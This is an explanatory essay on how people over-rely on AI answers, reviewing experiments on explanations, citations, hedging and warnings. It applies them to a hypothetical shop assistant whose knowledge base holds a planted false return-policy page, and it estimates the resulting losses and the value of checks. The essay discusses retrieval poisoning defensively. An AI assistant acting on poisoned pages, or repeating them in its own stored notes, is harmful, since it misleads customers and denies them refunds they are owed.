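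Most experiments show people questions with AI answers, some deliberately wrong, and count how often people give the same answer as the AI. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, point out that a match doesn't prove reliance, since people might have reached the same answer alone. Comparisons between groups are therefore more informative than any single percentage. In another method, described in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers plant plausible false statements in a chatbot's replies and measure how much they influence people's finished work. These statements stand in for errors caused by hallucination, outdated knowledge or prompt injection.

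### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers to exam and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, along with the models' usual explanations. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities did so 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore gave participants much less information about likely mistakes than the probabilities contained.

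On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, but would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept the model's. The models were older, and the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of the models' confidence, so wrong answers were unusually common.

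Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*. They showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. On average, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Another calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing force by mass.

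Wrong answers can also change what people believe. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people using a search page answered health questions less accurately when the AI Overview was wrong.

None of these tasks involved a company's rules. A shop's customer is probably less able to spot a false answer than the participants were, because a person can use school physics to catch a wrong acceleration but not a false return window.

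### Explanations, length and hedging

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted answers more when the explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

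Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether explanations also make people accept wrong answers. Each of 308 US adults answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

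| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the questions were hard. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. The differences between rows are therefore more useful than the rates themselves. When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost five.

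Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. One of these contradictory explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A customer gets a similar clue when a shop's AI assistant mentions both the 30-day and the 90-day page.

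Hedging can reduce overreliance. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. When some of those answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "There is uncertainty, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

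Hedges are most useful on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such hedging by selecting the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People then judged the model's reliability better, but their own answers were no more accurate. This kind of hedging also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and poisoned assistants are often no less confident in their wrong answers.

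### Citations and the pages behind them

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each reply. They trusted replies with citations more, even when the links were random ones taken from other people's questions. Relevant links raised trust more than random ones, but five links raised it no more than one.

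Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a similar test with 4,927 US adults, who read Google's AI answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust slightly, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing a good link with a broken or irrelevant one did not detectably change this effect.

These two experiments measured general trust, while Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment measured agreement with answers known to be wrong. In that experiment, sources alone cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern from two experiments, each with 90 people judging a chatbot's statements about data. Citations made correct statements seem more accurate and wrong ones less accurate.

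When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, probably because Theta's links led to real pages that were mostly accurate. At the shop, the link would lead to the false page, so a customer who clicked it would read "90 days" on the shop's own website and become more confident in the wrong answer.

People check few of the sources that AI answers cite. In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked a citation, if only by hovering over it, for 9.8% of the answers that had one. In the 2025 Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that people checked references most often with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Outside the laboratory, *Investigating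 Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it, though some of those visitors may have had no reason to check.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US users of AI, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time. The two findings are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say they verify answers some of the time.

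Showing the evidence on the same screen may work better than linking to it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checking factual claims could open the evidence beside the AI's verdict, and they judged the verdicts well regardless of the type of explanation provided. A shop could display the relevant policy sentence and the dates it applies next to each answer. Customers could then spot an expired promotion, but not a planted page with plausible dates.

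### Warnings and the correct answers they cost

A warning is useful if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. Li and Aral tested highlighting that marked statements green if other web content supported them and orange if it contradicted or didn't support them. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, almost twice as much as references had raised it, even though half of the highlighted answers contained green as well as orange.

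Warren and colleagues found that a "high confidence" label made answers seem slightly more accurate than a "low confidence" label did, whether or not the answers were correct. They also cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

The harm from such rejections depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose a shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are correct, and a general warning makes customers reject an extra 10% of both correct and false answers. Customers would then reject five more false answers and 95 more correct ones. The warning would do more good than harm only if accepting a false answer were more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

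Warnings about uncertainty can make people rely on AI answers more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, without helping them find its errors. Marking it on the relationships between statements led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the AI had already done the checking. Similarly, one of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had verified its answer.

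Training users has also had limited success. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues taught people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Participants became better at predicting the model's errors, but the study showed no gain in the accuracy of person and model together.

Forcing people to slow down may not be enough either. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, and they still rated right and wrong answers almost the same. The experiment had no group without the delay, so the delay may have helped a little. A required check at the shop would do more if it sent the customer to an independent record, such as the return deadline printed on her receipt.

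### Trained staff and wrong suggestions

Many organisations rely on employees to catch an AI assistant's mistakes. The the closest test to policy advice is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles and had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance programme. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong.

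The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers whose chatbot was 53% to 73% accurate scored 57%, and those with a chatbot at least 96% accurate scored 76%. Even the less accurate chatbots were better than none on average, but wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. The table covers the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

| Question difficulty | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
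|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The results for easy questions are the most worrying, because most caseworkers could answer these without help. A wrong suggestion cut their accuracy from 75% to about 30%, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four easy questions. A shop clerk who knows the 30-day rule could still accept an assistant's confident answer of 90 days.

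The same caseworkers relied too little on good suggestions. With a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, they scored about 20 points lower than if they had copied its answers. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot still got only 65% right. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy. They followed good and bad chatbots about equally often, which meant they trusted the bad ones too much.

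None of these experiments gave staff and customers the same questions, so we can't tell from them which group does better. Gosciak and colleagues also asked caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas in a real office they could open the manual. Still, the results show that experience alone is a poor safeguard, so a reviewer at the shop needs to compare each answer with the official rule.

The experiment grew out of a real chatbot, built by the company Nava, that draws on vetted documents and cites them directly. In Gosciak and colleagues' tests, the chatbot answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On a subset of 89 questions, its accuracy fell from 85% to 76% when it had to answer in its own words. Even with vetted documents, its answers were not reliable enough to use without checking.

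Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers' accuracy improved by an average of 40%. This appears to be a relative figure, since a rise from 49% to 70% is an increase of about 43%. It also describes a 14-week pilot in which use of the chatbot tended to decline, and caseworkers who stop using a helpful tool miss its correct answers as well as its errors.

### Trust after an error

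People's trust falls sharply once they learn that an answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot, told them whether its answer was correct, then asked again. The difference in trust between participants who got correct answers and those who got wrong ones had a Cohen's d (the gap between the average ratings divided by their typical spread) of 0.08 before they were told and 1.94 afterwards.

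If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, these values can be converted to probabilities. Before the reveal, a randomly chosen person who saw a correct answer would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw a wrong answer about 52% of the time, barely above chance. After the reveal, this would rise to about 91%. Confidence labels and source icons no longer made any detectable difference after the reveal.

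Confidence labels may still affect how people react when an answer turns out to be wrong. In the interviews, people were more forgiving of a wrong answer if the chatbot had labeled it low-confidence. One interviewee said he would be "very mad" about a wrong answer labeled high-confidence and would probably stop using AI.

It is less clear whether a customer would also lose trust in the shop, because the chatbot in the experiment didn't represent any organisation. The cancellations at Cursor suggest that customers can lose trust in the company too, although Cursor's customers were also angry about being logged out. The experiment also can't show whether trust recovers, because participants gave their second rating immediately. Recovery probably depends on what the company does next. A customer has less reason to leave a shop that honours its assistant's answer than one that refuses to take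 back the jacket.

Trust falls only if people find out. A customer who never learns that an answer was false may ask the assistant again next time.

### What one false page costs

These findings make it possible to estimate the harm from one false page. The shop's daily loss is

daily loss = false answers × share acted on × average loss

Take the 108 false answers a day from the earlier example, and suppose that customers act on 70% of them and that each case costs the customer or the shop an average of $40:

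108 × 0.7 × $40 = $3,024 a day

All three numbers are invented. The 70% is plausible, since caseworkers in the study by Gosciak and colleagues said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and people in the 2025 Theta experiment agreed with 68% to 83% of wrong answers. But people who agree with an answer in a paid study might not risk money on it.

The total also depends on how long the page stays in the knowledge base.

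| Situation | False answers per day | Share acted on | Days until removal | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 108 | 0.70 | 30 | $90,720 |
| One customer in ten checks her receipt | 108 | 0.63 | 30 | $81,648 |
| Staff stop half of the false answers | 54 | 0.70 | 30 | $45,360 |
| Daily test finds the page | 108 | 0.70 | 1 | $3,024 |

Customers' own checks save little because few people make them. The second row also depends on the receipt giving the correct deadline. Customers who checked by following the assistant's link to the false page would save nothing.

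Staff review halves the loss in this example but adds two costs. Suppose an employee earning $25 an hour spends two minutes on each of the 200 daily answers, which costs about $167 a day. She also wrongly rejects 20% of the correct answers, at a cost of $10 each in delays and lost sales. While the false page is live, 92 answers a day are correct, so these rejections cost $184 a day. With the remaining loss of $1,512, the total is $1,512 + $167 + $184 = $1,863 a day, which is $1,161 less than without review.

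On days without a false page, all 200 answers are correct, and reviewing them costs $567 for no benefit. On these figures, reviewing every answer pays for itself only if a false page is live on about one day in three. A shop where false pages are less frequent should review only the answers that could cost the most.

Faster detection is much cheaper. Each morning, software could ask the assistant about the return window in five ways and compare the answers with the official 30 days. With 54% of answers false, a single question would miss the poisoned page 46% of the time. If the results are independent, all five questions would miss it only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). The test covers only the rules the shop thinks to include.

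Waiting for complaints is slower because the harm is often delayed. A customer who asks on day 10 may not return until day 60, so the shop could hear of the problem seven weeks after the false answer. By then her 30-day deadline has passed, and removing the page won't help her. But if the shop finds the page on day 12 and its logs show who received the answer, it can email her the correct deadline while she still has 18 days left.

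### When no person reads the answer

People do not follow every false answer. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, caseworkers answered correctly 18.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. A program that treats the assistant's answer as an instruction will act on false answers too, unless someone has built in a check.

If the assistant passes "90 days" to software that issues refunds automatically, the share of false answers acted on rises from 0.7 to 1. The daily loss then rises from $3,024 to $4,320, or $129,600 over 30 days. The loss per case could also rise if a reseller exploited the error.

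A false restriction does a different kind of damage, because it can deny customers refunds they are owed. If the page falsely listed a 14-day refund window, the software might close a valid claim made on day 20 and send the customer a standard rejection. She would have little chance of spotting the mistake because she would never see the assistant's reasoning or the page behind it, and the shop's accounts would show the unpaid refund as a saving.

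The assistant's own notes can also reinforce the error. If the software stores them in the knowledge base, a later search might retrieve the true page, the false page and two notes that repeat the 90-day rule. Three passages would then support the false answer and one would contradict it, although all three come from the false page. If this raised the model's adoption of the false rule from 60% to 80%, false answers would rise from 108 to 144 a day (0.9 × 0.8 × 200). With automatic refunds, the daily loss would be $5,760.

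To prevent this, the shop could keep notes written by the assistant out of the index it uses for policy questions. If the shop needs them there, the software should record which page each note relied on, so staff can remove the notes together with the page.
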